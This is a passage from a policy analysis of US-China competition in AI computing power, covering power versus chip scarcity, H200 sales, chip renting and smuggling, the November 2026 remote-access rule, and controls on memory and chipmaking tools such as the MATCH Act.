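They also cited the rising price of renting older Nvidia chips, but this is weaker evidence. A customer who rents a chip also gets the building and the electricity, so the price would rise if any of the three were scarce. Full production lines are stronger evidence. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens, so a severe power shortage should reduce chip orders rather than leave warehouses full of unused chips.

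Morgan Stanley's warning came about six months later, so power may have become the scarcer input during 2026. Chips and power can also be scarce at the same time, because one company can lack chips while another lacks buildings to put them in. Nvidia seems worried enough to act. 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to help SB Energy build, and that it warned in its latest results that shortages of land, power or buildings could hurt it.

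American capacity is still growing fast, whatever is holding companies back. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the Stargate project had 0.3 GW running at its unfinished Abilene site in April 2026. By November, Epoch AI put the site at about 0.8 GW of IT power. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven.

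Computing capacity grows faster than power because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. The two doubling times imply that computing per unit of power rises about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware in general. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. An operator that can't get more power can therefore still add compute by replacing old chips with new ones, although replacing them early is expensive.

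### How much would have to stay switched off

Nvidia will ship chips equivalent to about 23 million H100s in 2026. If 70% go to American companies, those companies will get the equivalent of 16.1 million H100s, or 18 times Huawei's 0.88 million. Power shortages would have to keep about 95% of those new American chips switched off to bring the American total down to Huawei's level.

Huawei's output of 0.88 million H100e would need about 0.75 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency. Power shortages would cancel the American lead only if American companies connected less than that in the whole of 2026, and Abilene alone added roughly 0.5 GW between April and November. If Morgan Stanley's power shortfall of a third applied to this year's chips, 10.7 million H100e would still run, 12 times Huawei's output.

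If the only new capacity were instead the 5 GW that Currence saw under construction, and cooling and other overhead added 50% to the IT power, 3.3 GW would be left for computing, enough for 3.9 million H100e. American companies would still add more than four times as much computing power as Huawei makes, even with more than two-thirds of the year's planned capacity failing to open.

China also imports and rents chips. A generous count of what it could gain in a year includes 1.1 million H100e from all Chinese chipmakers, 0.3 million from smuggling, and 0.6 million from the 600,000 Nvidia H200s held up in Hong Kong. Renting could add another 1.8 million, the growth that the South China Morning Post's figures implied for 2027 before the November rule. The total is 3.8 million, far more than China is likely to get while Beijing blocks the H200s and Washington restricts renting.

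The other comparison is between each side's total chips. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, or 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million for China, including rented and smuggled chips, with an upper estimate of 4.8 million.

| Comparison | United States (H100e) | China (H100e) | US share that would have to be off |
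|---|---|---|---|
| New chips in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei only | 16.1 million | 0.88 million | 95% |
| New chips in a year, with China's imports and rentals | 16.1 million | 3.8 million | 76% |
| All chips, ChinaTalk's central estimate | 14.4 million | 2.8 million | 81% |
| All chips, ChinaTalk's upper estimate | 14.4 million | 4.8 million | 67% |

The total sold worldwide is uncertain too, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 15 million H100e by late 2025 would lower the 81% to 74%. But most of the chips in the last two rows are already running, so a shortage of new power wouldn't affect them. The American lead would disappear only if American companies turned off most of their working machines.

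### What these sums leave out

The 23 million figure excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. These chips also need electricity, so if power is the limit, they add to the number of idle chips rather than to the compute in use. But they make it much less likely that the United States will run out of chips for its existing data centers.

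American companies can also build abroad. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America's share of the power capacity in newly proposed giant data centres fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. A chip in Norway is as useful to its American owner as one in Virginia, but it may be less useful to the US government, which has less control over what happens there.

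The power argument is stronger when comparing each country's largest AI project instead of national totals. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into a single project, which would then have 10% of the world total. The leading American company has 15 to 20%. In that scenario, the American company would fall level with the Chinese project if it lost a third to a half of its compute. Morgan Stanley's forecast shortfall is about a third.

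These shares are assumptions in a scenario, and China is far from that level of concentration. The richest American labs can also outbid everyone else for power, so a national shortage would hurt smaller companies first. Still, a single American lab could lose its lead to a power shortage long before the country did.

### If the shortage gets worse every year

The strongest objection to these calculations is that they cover only 2026. If chip production keeps outpacing the American power supply, as Musk and Huang expect, the share of idle chips will rise each year.

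The shortage could well get worse. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, which would give American companies about 70 million. If computing per watt improves by 40% a year from Colossus 2's level, those chips will need about 30 GW of new IT power. Dylan Patel expected America to add roughly 20 GW in 2026. If it adds no more than that in 2028, a third of the new chips won't run. He thinks that by 2030 the world could make enough chips each year to use 200 GW. If 70% of them were meant for the United States and it still added only 20 GW, 86% of the American share would lack power.

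Even so, the United States would stay well ahead with the chips it could power. With the same gains in efficiency, 20 GW of new capacity in 2030 would power about 90 million H100e. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million that year in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. For Huawei to catch up by 2030, the United States would have to add less than 4 GW that year, a fifth of Dylan Patel's figure for 2026. If chips became no more efficient after 2026, it would have to add less than about 15 GW.

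It is easier to imagine China catching up after 2030. Suppose Huawei produces 18 million H100e in 2030 and then doubles its output every year. Its output would overtake America's annual additions of compute in 2035 if America keeps adding 20 GW a year, or in 2033 if America adds only 10 GW a year. For this to happen, American construction would have to stop growing for most of a decade, while Huawei kept doubling its output despite its shortages of memory and, later, wafers.

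Construction of American data centres could stall. Local opposition is growing, and China is the largest producer of the transformers and switchgear that connect data centres to the grid, so Beijing could slow construction by limiting exports. But Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, which leaves them time to respond before 2033. If America couldn't power all the chips, Nvidia would also have a strong incentive to sell the rest abroad. Some of those buyers might rent them to Chinese companies, if US rules allowed it.

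## What each view implies for selling and renting chips to Chinese companies

How much the United States gains by withholding chips depends on whether Chinese companies can replace them. Suppose Washington stops them from buying 100,000 Nvidia H200s, each equivalent to about one H100e. If Huawei can replace these chips, it makes about 130,000 more Ascend 910Cs, which need some 260 MW. China then has the same computing power, and Nvidia loses the sale. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Chinese companies can't replace the H200s, and China has about 100,000 H100e less than it would have had.

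China could easily supply the 260 MW, which is less than the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. Finding 130,000 910Cs would be harder, because that is almost a third of the number Huawei is making in 2026, and Huawei is running out of memory for them. So abundant electricity doesn't make the controls pointless unless chips are abundant too.

While chips are scarce, spare electricity makes each imported chip more useful. After Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Chinese data centres were standing empty with the power on, Patel argued to him in April 2026 that China would gain compute from every chip it received. Their owners can use a new chip at once, while an American company that waits a year for a grid connection loses a fifth of the output of a chip that lasts five years. The empty data centres are therefore an argument for export controls, unless Huang is also right that China can fill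 them with its own chips.

Selling chips to China would shrink America's lead in compute even if American companies lacked the power to run those chips themselves. On the totals in the previous section, the United States has about 5.1 times as much compute as China. Selling China a million H200s that American companies couldn't plug in would reduce that ratio to 3.8. If American companies could have used the chips, the ratio would fall only slightly further, to 3.5. Rhodium Group's forecast for 2027 is just as sensitive to how many chips Washington lets China buy, smuggle and rent.

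Over several years, each chip sold may add less than this suggests. Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia have less reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei has fewer orders and less money to expand. Huang's main argument for selling is about this longer period.

### Huang's case for selling

Part of Huang's case against the controls would stand even if China were short of electricity. He describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and wants American companies to win every layer. He told Patel that the controls make American chip companies give up the world's second-largest market for the benefit of the companies that make models.

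His most important reason is developers. He said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that programmers write for the chips most people already have and then find it hard to switch. When Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in, Huang answered, "We are not a car." A driver can easily change brands, but computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the two main families of ordinary processors, have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them.

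Selling chips to China also brings in revenue. Huang puts China at about 40% of the world's technology industry, and McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue there before the controls. Patel wanted Huang to concede that every additional chip helps Chinese labs, and Huang asked Patel to concede that every additional sale also helps American industry.

Huang also worries that Chinese hardware will become the standard abroad. Chinese labs publish many of the leading open models. If the labs design these models for Huawei's chips, he expects buyers in India, the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia to choose Chinese machines because the models work best on them. He thinks American policy has already caused the United States to lose its telecommunications equipment industry in this way. He doesn't want to sell China everything, though. He thinks the United States should get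 the newest chips first and have the most of them, and that American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use AI for.

Patel doubted that the lock-in was that strong, because American labs already run their models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. He also noted that Huawei's 7 nm chips would have to compete abroad with Nvidia chips several generations ahead. Huang replied that moving a model to a different chip takes a lot of work, and that a buyer in a developing country wants a model that runs well without modification.

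Events since then partly support Huang. He had said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei first. Later that month DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, and it now serves live traffic on them. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, predicted that the newest US controls would "speed up" China's chip industry and that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

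The fear about standards is less convincing while chips are scarce, because Huawei can't spread its platform abroad without chips to export. It shelved its plans for foreign sales in September because it couldn't meet demand at home. Selling more Nvidia chips to Chinese companies might free some of Huawei's Ascend chips for export.

The revenue argument depends on whether Nvidia has other customers for the same chips. Huang himself said demand was greater than the whole industry could supply. If he is right, Nvidia can sell most of those chips elsewhere and loses little for now by not selling them in China. The Chinese market would matter much more if American companies ran out of electricity to run new chips, so this argument depends partly on America's electricity supply rather than China's.

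Patel also thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete in China and that China would manage just as well without Nvidia. Huang saw no contradiction, since people without a better choice take the one they have. His answer is consistent, but it implies that Chinese companies lose something when they can't buy from Nvidia. Huang said they mainly lose ease of programming. A lab that waits a year for Huawei's chips also loses time.

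### The H20 and the H200

The US government banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had argued for a ban in *The H20 Problem*. Although the H20 is slow at arithmetic, it runs models 20% faster than the banned H100. China had bought the chip in large numbers, but after the US lifted its ban, the Chinese government refused to let more in.

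On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and is much better for training. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule providing for case-by-case licences. According to the Federal Register text, an exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers. It must also show that the order won't take factory capacity away from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government takes a 25% levy. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the levy's legal basis debatable and doubts that Washington can enforce the rule's conditions inside China.

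That post cites an estimate by CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the 50% cap would allow the equivalent of 900,000 H200s. IFP (2026) puts the limit at up to a million chips. McGuire wrote just after the announcement, before the cap existed, and considered sales of three million in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The table compares these figures with the 0.88 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

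| H200s | What the figure describes | Multiple of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | Chips waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 0.7 |
| 900,000 | CNAS estimate of the cap | 1.0 |
| Up to 1 million | IFP estimate of the cap | 1.1 |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3.4 |

IFP estimates that a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make in 2026, which implies Chinese production of only about 250,000 H100e. On that estimate, buying the million H200s would multiply China's supply of new computing power that year by about five. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is higher, and with an allowance for Huawei's Chinese rivals, the same purchase would roughly double the supply.

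McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make domestically in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. That estimate still looks sound, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about a million H100e in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory, and Huawei would need several favourable surprises to reach three million. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the H200s equally, each would get 750,000. McGuire noted that one company's share, in a single building, would be three times the size of the largest AI data centre then running. It would now be about two-thirds the size of Colossus 2. At Horinger's figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all three million would use less than 0.4% of China's average electricity generation.

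The scenario's chip count is weak because it is three times what the cap seems to allow and depends on Beijing permitting the imports.

### Why Beijing turns chips away

Beijing's refusals have left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. This is evidence against the view that China is desperate for chips, because a government that thought compute was its scarcest resource would be unlikely to leave them there.

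McGuire thought Beijing had refused the H20 either because it didn't realise how few chips its own factories can make or, far more likely, because it was holding out for something better. Washington's offer of the H200 in December 2025 seemed to support the second explanation, but Beijing has since kept the H200 out as well. It may still be bargaining, this time for the Blackwell chips that Trump had declined to sell, but that would mean it has accepted another year of shortage in the hope of getting them.

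Beijing's behaviour suggests that it doesn't agree with Huang that Chinese companies have enough chips. It asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which it would have had little reason to do if chips were plentiful. It also allowed Chinese companies to rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad.

Beijing probably knows that chips are scarce and is keeping H200s out anyway. This doesn't help Huawei sell more chips this year, because Huawei can already sell all it makes. But it forces Chinese engineers to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips and assures SMIC and CXMT that they will still have customers once their new factories are built. In effect, Beijing shares Huang's belief that developers' habits matter and wants those habits to favour Huawei.

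Beijing also has good reason not to depend on Nvidia. In 19 months, Washington banned H20 sales to China, allowed them again, approved the H200 and then restricted chip rentals. A Chinese lab that builds everything around Nvidia's chips can't know whether it will be able to buy the next generation.

This weakens Huang's case, because American permission isn't enough to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform if Beijing wants them to leave. Huang would say that the controls drove Beijing to this policy, and he may be right, but lifting them now might not reverse it.

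Renting greatly reduced the computing power China lost by reserving its home market for Huawei, because Chinese companies could train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Now that Washington has restricted renting, the H200s in Hong Kong are more valuable to those companies. If Beijing lets the chips in over the next few months, it probably considers the shortage too severe to accept. If it doesn't, it is willing to give up a great deal of computing power for independence.

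### Smuggled chips

Sales controls depend on enforcement, and Chinese buyers have found many ways around them. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled chips provide almost as much compute as all the foreign chips China has bought legally.

The trade seems to have grown in 2026. Nanos and colleagues found that the average price of servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply that year and passed the average for servers shipped to the United States, which suggests that AI machines make up an unusually large share of that traffic. They think re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips reaching China. New licence requirements in South-East Asia would do little to stop those re-exports.

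Smuggling Nvidia chips is risky and expensive, and there would be little reason to do it if a few extra Huawei Ascend chips and some cheap electricity did the same job. Some of the smugglers' customers are surely paying for Nvidia's software, as Huang could argue, but that can't be the whole explanation, because customers are also queuing for Huawei's chips.

Demand is so far ahead of supply that Chinese companies would probably want both licensed H200s and smuggled chips. Some people argue that legal sales would at least replace some of the smuggling and show Washington where the chips are, but this assumes that licensed chips would displace smuggled ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise concludes that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and warns that the sales make enforcement harder.

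### Why renting was legal

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia chip could usually rent one. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. The customer received only the results of a calculation, so no controlled item crossed a border. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains this history.

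Several attempts to change this failed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule included limited steps against cloud access, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026, over objections from industry groups and foreign governments.

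Renting a chip to a Chinese company gives it nearly as much compute as selling it one, but gives Washington more control. A rented chip stays in a country such as Malaysia or Norway, where its owner can cut off the customer, while a chip in Shanghai keeps working whatever Washington decides later. The rented chip also doesn't use Chinese electricity, so China's power surplus doesn't affect its value. Someone who believes that chips are the binding constraint could therefore favour renting over selling, because renting earns money from Chinese demand and the United States can stop it at any time. However, labs can train a dangerous model during the rental and keep it afterwards.

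### What the November rule requires

The new rule came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. He was back in charge by early December, and the rule is still in place.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the hardware according to its use, rather than declaring remote access to be an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence for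 that change of use. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

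The threshold of 760 H100s is low. Training DeepSeek's V3, a model from late 2024, would take that many chips about five months, and training Meituan's LongCat-2.0 would take them nearly a year. A data centre below the threshold can serve a modest number of users or run experiments, but it's of little use for training a frontier model.

A company that rents out chips might try to split a large order among many small sites. Morrison Foerster says that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work and data as a single system. Separate sites would be legal, but it would take about 1,350 of them, each just below the threshold, to replace the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies were renting. They would be useless for a large training run, because the chips in one must constantly exchange results. Serving users is easier to split up, so any renting that continues without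 licences will probably be for serving users.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so ByteDance can keep using rented chips to choose videos for TikTok's users. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." This is a serious threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

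Exporters need a separate licence for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to use those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to rent more than 760 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese customers there. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

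The rule leaves at least one large gap. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out, because chips that never leave the country need no export licence.

### The first weeks

Chinese companies reacted quickly. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reports that all three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of that budget. Alibaba, which had planned to spend even more abroad, will put more money into T-Head, its own chip unit. ByteDance will spend more on its own designs and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

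Tencent's money will buy less computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia. If Tencent spent 15 billion yuan entirely on Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, it would get about 140,000 H100e. The same sum would buy about 112,000 Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, or 56,000 H100e. That many chips would be more than a third of the 950DTs that Huawei will make in 2026, and 15 billion yuan is only half of Tencent's Nvidia budget. Reuters' sources say domestic production can't keep up with demand. They expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027.

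The companies' response to the rule is some of the best evidence on whether chips or electricity is the binding constraint, because the rule took away chips but left China's electricity supply unchanged. The companies are planning to spend less, and Alibaba is considering a cut to its long-term target of 20 GW of data centres. If power could make up for chips, they would be building larger data centres at home and filling them with Huawei's Ascend chips.

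The companies sound calmer in public. Tencent expects the rule to slow its training but not its existing services. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that cloud revenue growth might slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, then recover to 50% or more by 2028, Ganglani reports. He kept the company's target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue for 2030 and said T-Head's chips could already train very large models, but he doesn't expect T-Head's production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028. Alibaba also warned that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans outside China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

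Smaller companies seem worse off. Z.AI's next flagship model is behind schedule, and Moonshot AI warned that without overseas computing the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Both companies had an incentive to stress the harm while BIS was taking comments, though a delay of that size is plausible for a lab that rents most of its chips.

The rule also removes one way for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad without individual licences, and TSMC has suspended some of their orders and steered the designers towards much older processes. Some of the domestic chips meant to replace Nvidia's may therefore be late too.

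In South-East Asia, the rule affected lending first. Within a week of it taking effect, four loans for data centres with Chinese customers, worth $7.8 billion in total, were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders. None had collapsed by late November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). A wider count by SemiAnalysis puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. If they don't vet buyers carefully, some of those chips could end up in China.

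The rule's largest effect may be to prevent growth in renting. Before the rule, the South China Morning Post projected that Chinese companies would rent another 1.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. If renting doesn't grow at all, China's chipmakers would have to make more than two and a half times as much compute in 2027 as in 2026 to match this year's output and also replace the lost 1.8 million H100e. The gap will be larger if BIS also forces existing customers out in February.

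AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond by training at home and serving users from abroad. That would fit the rule, since small separate sites can serve users, but it would use the chips poorly. Huawei's chips are much better at running models than at training them, so the labs would be using their weakest hardware for the hardest job. H200s would help greatly with training, and Beijing has 600,000 of them waiting across the border.

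Much depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and in early December the big Chinese companies still hadn't decided how much spending to move because they didn't know. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold or grant licences generously. Congress could go further by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access as well as chip exports, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. That could close the gap for data centres on American soil.

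## What each view implies for controls on memory and chipmaking tools

Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking tools affect how fast China can make its own chips, while chip sales and rentals affect how much compute Chinese companies have this year. If Huang is right that electricity already makes up for weak chips, the controls cost Western suppliers sales and achieve little. If he is wrong, their value depends on how long China would stay short of chips without the controls.

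### What the rules cover now

The United States has required a licence to send HBM to China since December 2024. The rule covers memory that moves more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area, which included every kind of HBM then in production. It applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron because, under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

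The controls on chipmaking tools have more gaps. The Biden administration tightened them every year until December 2024, and the Trump administration has made no substantive change since, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Allied countries' rules differ from American ones mainly on servicing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in China's advanced plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, and they keep full-time staff there to calibrate machines and replace parts. American companies therefore lose revenue while SMIC's lithography machines, which no American company makes, keep running.

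Congress is considering a bill that would close this gap, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act.

| Item | Supply to China now | Under the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Licence required, even for Korean HBM | Not covered |
| EUV lithography | Barred | Barred by statute |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML may sell some models | Barred, except to existing foreign-owned plants |
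| Servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron at advanced plants | Allowed | Licence required |
| Bonding and inspection tools for stacked chips | Mostly uncontrolled | Barred at covered plants |

### The MATCH Act

Members of both chambers introduced the bill in April 2026. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) argues that allied companies sell China tools and servicing that American companies are not allowed to provide. The bill would ban sales of "chokepoint" tools anywhere in China. Representative Baumgartner's office says this would include immersion DUV machines, even for making older types of chip (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). The bill would also cut off particular companies' plants from almost all foreign equipment. Senate Democrats list these companies as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

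A newer version of the text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in June, covers every advanced plant in China except existing ones with foreign owners. It defines a chokepoint tool as one that no Chinese company makes in high volume and at comparable quality, and it lists some tools that count whether or not they meet that test. Servicing includes remote help, software updates and training. The amendment also treats Chinese toolmakers as restricted plants, which could cut them off from the foreign parts they use in their machines.

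Allies would have a deadline to adopt the same rules, and if they missed it, Washington would impose its own on their companies. The original deadline was 150 days, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) made it 240, with one possible extension of 60. According to ChinaTalk, the bill would make American controls nearly permanent because no president could lift them alone. However, both House texts would expire after five years.

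A long deadline gives Chinese companies time to stockpile, as they did with HBM before the 2024 control took effect. The House text would give them up to ten months to buy tools, and its clause on extensions acknowledges this risk. Limits on servicing would make stockpiled tools less useful, since a lithography machine needs constant maintenance and new parts.

The bill was not yet law in early December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it on 22 April, The Next Web reports. In July the Senate's managers planned to add it and two chip-export bills to the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep stronger chip and tool controls in the final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills to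 the defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who considers the MATCH Act too broad, said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)). He still expects enough support for further limits on chip technology.

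### How much compute the HBM control removes

Epoch AI estimated how far smuggling could undermine the HBM control. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it, its output would rise from just under one million H100e to about 11 million, still only about 11% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at the very low price of $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

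Epoch AI uses this result to show that smuggling wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. The result also gives a rough idea of what would happen if Washington dropped the control and Huawei bought the same memory legally. Huawei would make 11 times as much compute. Running it would take 23 to 40 GW of IT power, or 2 to 3% of China's average generation in 2025, so electricity would not prevent its use.

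Even if China could buy foreign memory, a shortage of processor dies might limit its AI computing power. With today's dies and yields, making 11 million H100 equivalents would take about 73,000 wafers a month, nearly all the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2027. Huawei would therefore get the full benefit of foreign memory only if SMIC could buy more chipmaking tools. This is the best argument for controlling memory and tools together, since each control limits what China would gain if the other failed.

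In Epoch AI's test, a ban on HBM sales also removes about four times as much compute per dollar of lost sales as a ban on Nvidia B300 sales. $1 billion of HBM lets Huawei make about 250,000 H100e, because China supplies everything else in the chip. The same money would buy 25,000 B300s at $40,000 each, or about 62,000 H100e. The advantage would disappear if HBM cost $60 per gigabyte. The Korean memory makers probably lose little revenue for now, since memory is scarce everywhere and they have other buyers.

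The control on memory will matter less as CXMT improves and weak processors become a bigger constraint on Huawei. Controls on lithography would then matter more, because they keep SMIC from making denser chips.

Huawei hopes to get around the density limit by stacking processor dies, and most of the tools for that are not under export controls. Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, took a record €250 million of orders in the last quarter of 2025, more than double the year before. Unit orders for its hybrid bonders more than doubled again in early 2026. Besi doesn't say how many of the orders came from China, but Chinese customers made up almost half of its sales by then. A control imposed in 2027 may therefore come after Huawei's suppliers have bought enough machines to start stacking dies.

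### Whether a servicing ban would work

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think China's most advanced machines would stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew. ChinaTalk itself expects less disruption, because both companies mostly hire local engineers, who would still be in China and could do the same work for SMIC at higher pay.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser light source in a DUV machine wears out, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing RSLaser could supply substitutes, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already nearly good enough for advanced chips, though Chinese companies couldn't quickly make enough of them. But if ASML's lithography machines broke down and no Chinese machine could replace them,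 China might lose most of its advanced chipmaking for several years.

Nobody outside SMIC's plants can say whether a ban on servicing its chipmaking tools would have a small or an enormous effect. SMIC has had years of warning, so it probably holds more spare parts than outsiders know.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The main objection to controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese suppliers. CXMT, the clearest example, is going ahead with HBM3E despite poor yields because Chinese chip designers cannot buy enough elsewhere. If Samsung could sell to them freely, few would pay more for CXMT's slower memory. With less money and practice, CXMT would probably improve more slowly.

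Something similar may be happening with software. Epoch AI expects the controls to push Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips, where they find faults that Huawei can fix. Chinese labs may also be more willing than American ones to tell a chip designer how their next models will work, so Huawei could design its chips around those models.

But China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Beijing set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. CXMT and YMTC were founded in 2016, and a second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019. SMIC had made a 7 nm chip by July 2022. A third fund of 344 billion yuan followed in 2024.

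The larger third fund is weak evidence that the controls made Beijing try harder, because spending was already rising. The second fund was about 50% larger than the first. But the second fund also came after Washington barred sales to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so it doesn't show what China would have done without American pressure. A fair comparison would have to start before 2018, but China's chip industry was much smaller then.

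Comparing tools that Washington controls with tools it doesn't may better show how controls affect China's shift to domestic tools. Chinese companies are developing their own versions of both lithography machines, which they can't freely buy abroad, and bonding machines, which they can. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, while Besi was still free to sell in China. Beijing evidently wants domestic tools even where foreign ones are legal, just as it wants domestic alternatives to Nvidia's H200 chip. Yet Chinese chipmakers keep buying from Besi, which suggests that they would adopt domestic tools more slowly without controls. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese buyers know that Washington could control bonding tools next.

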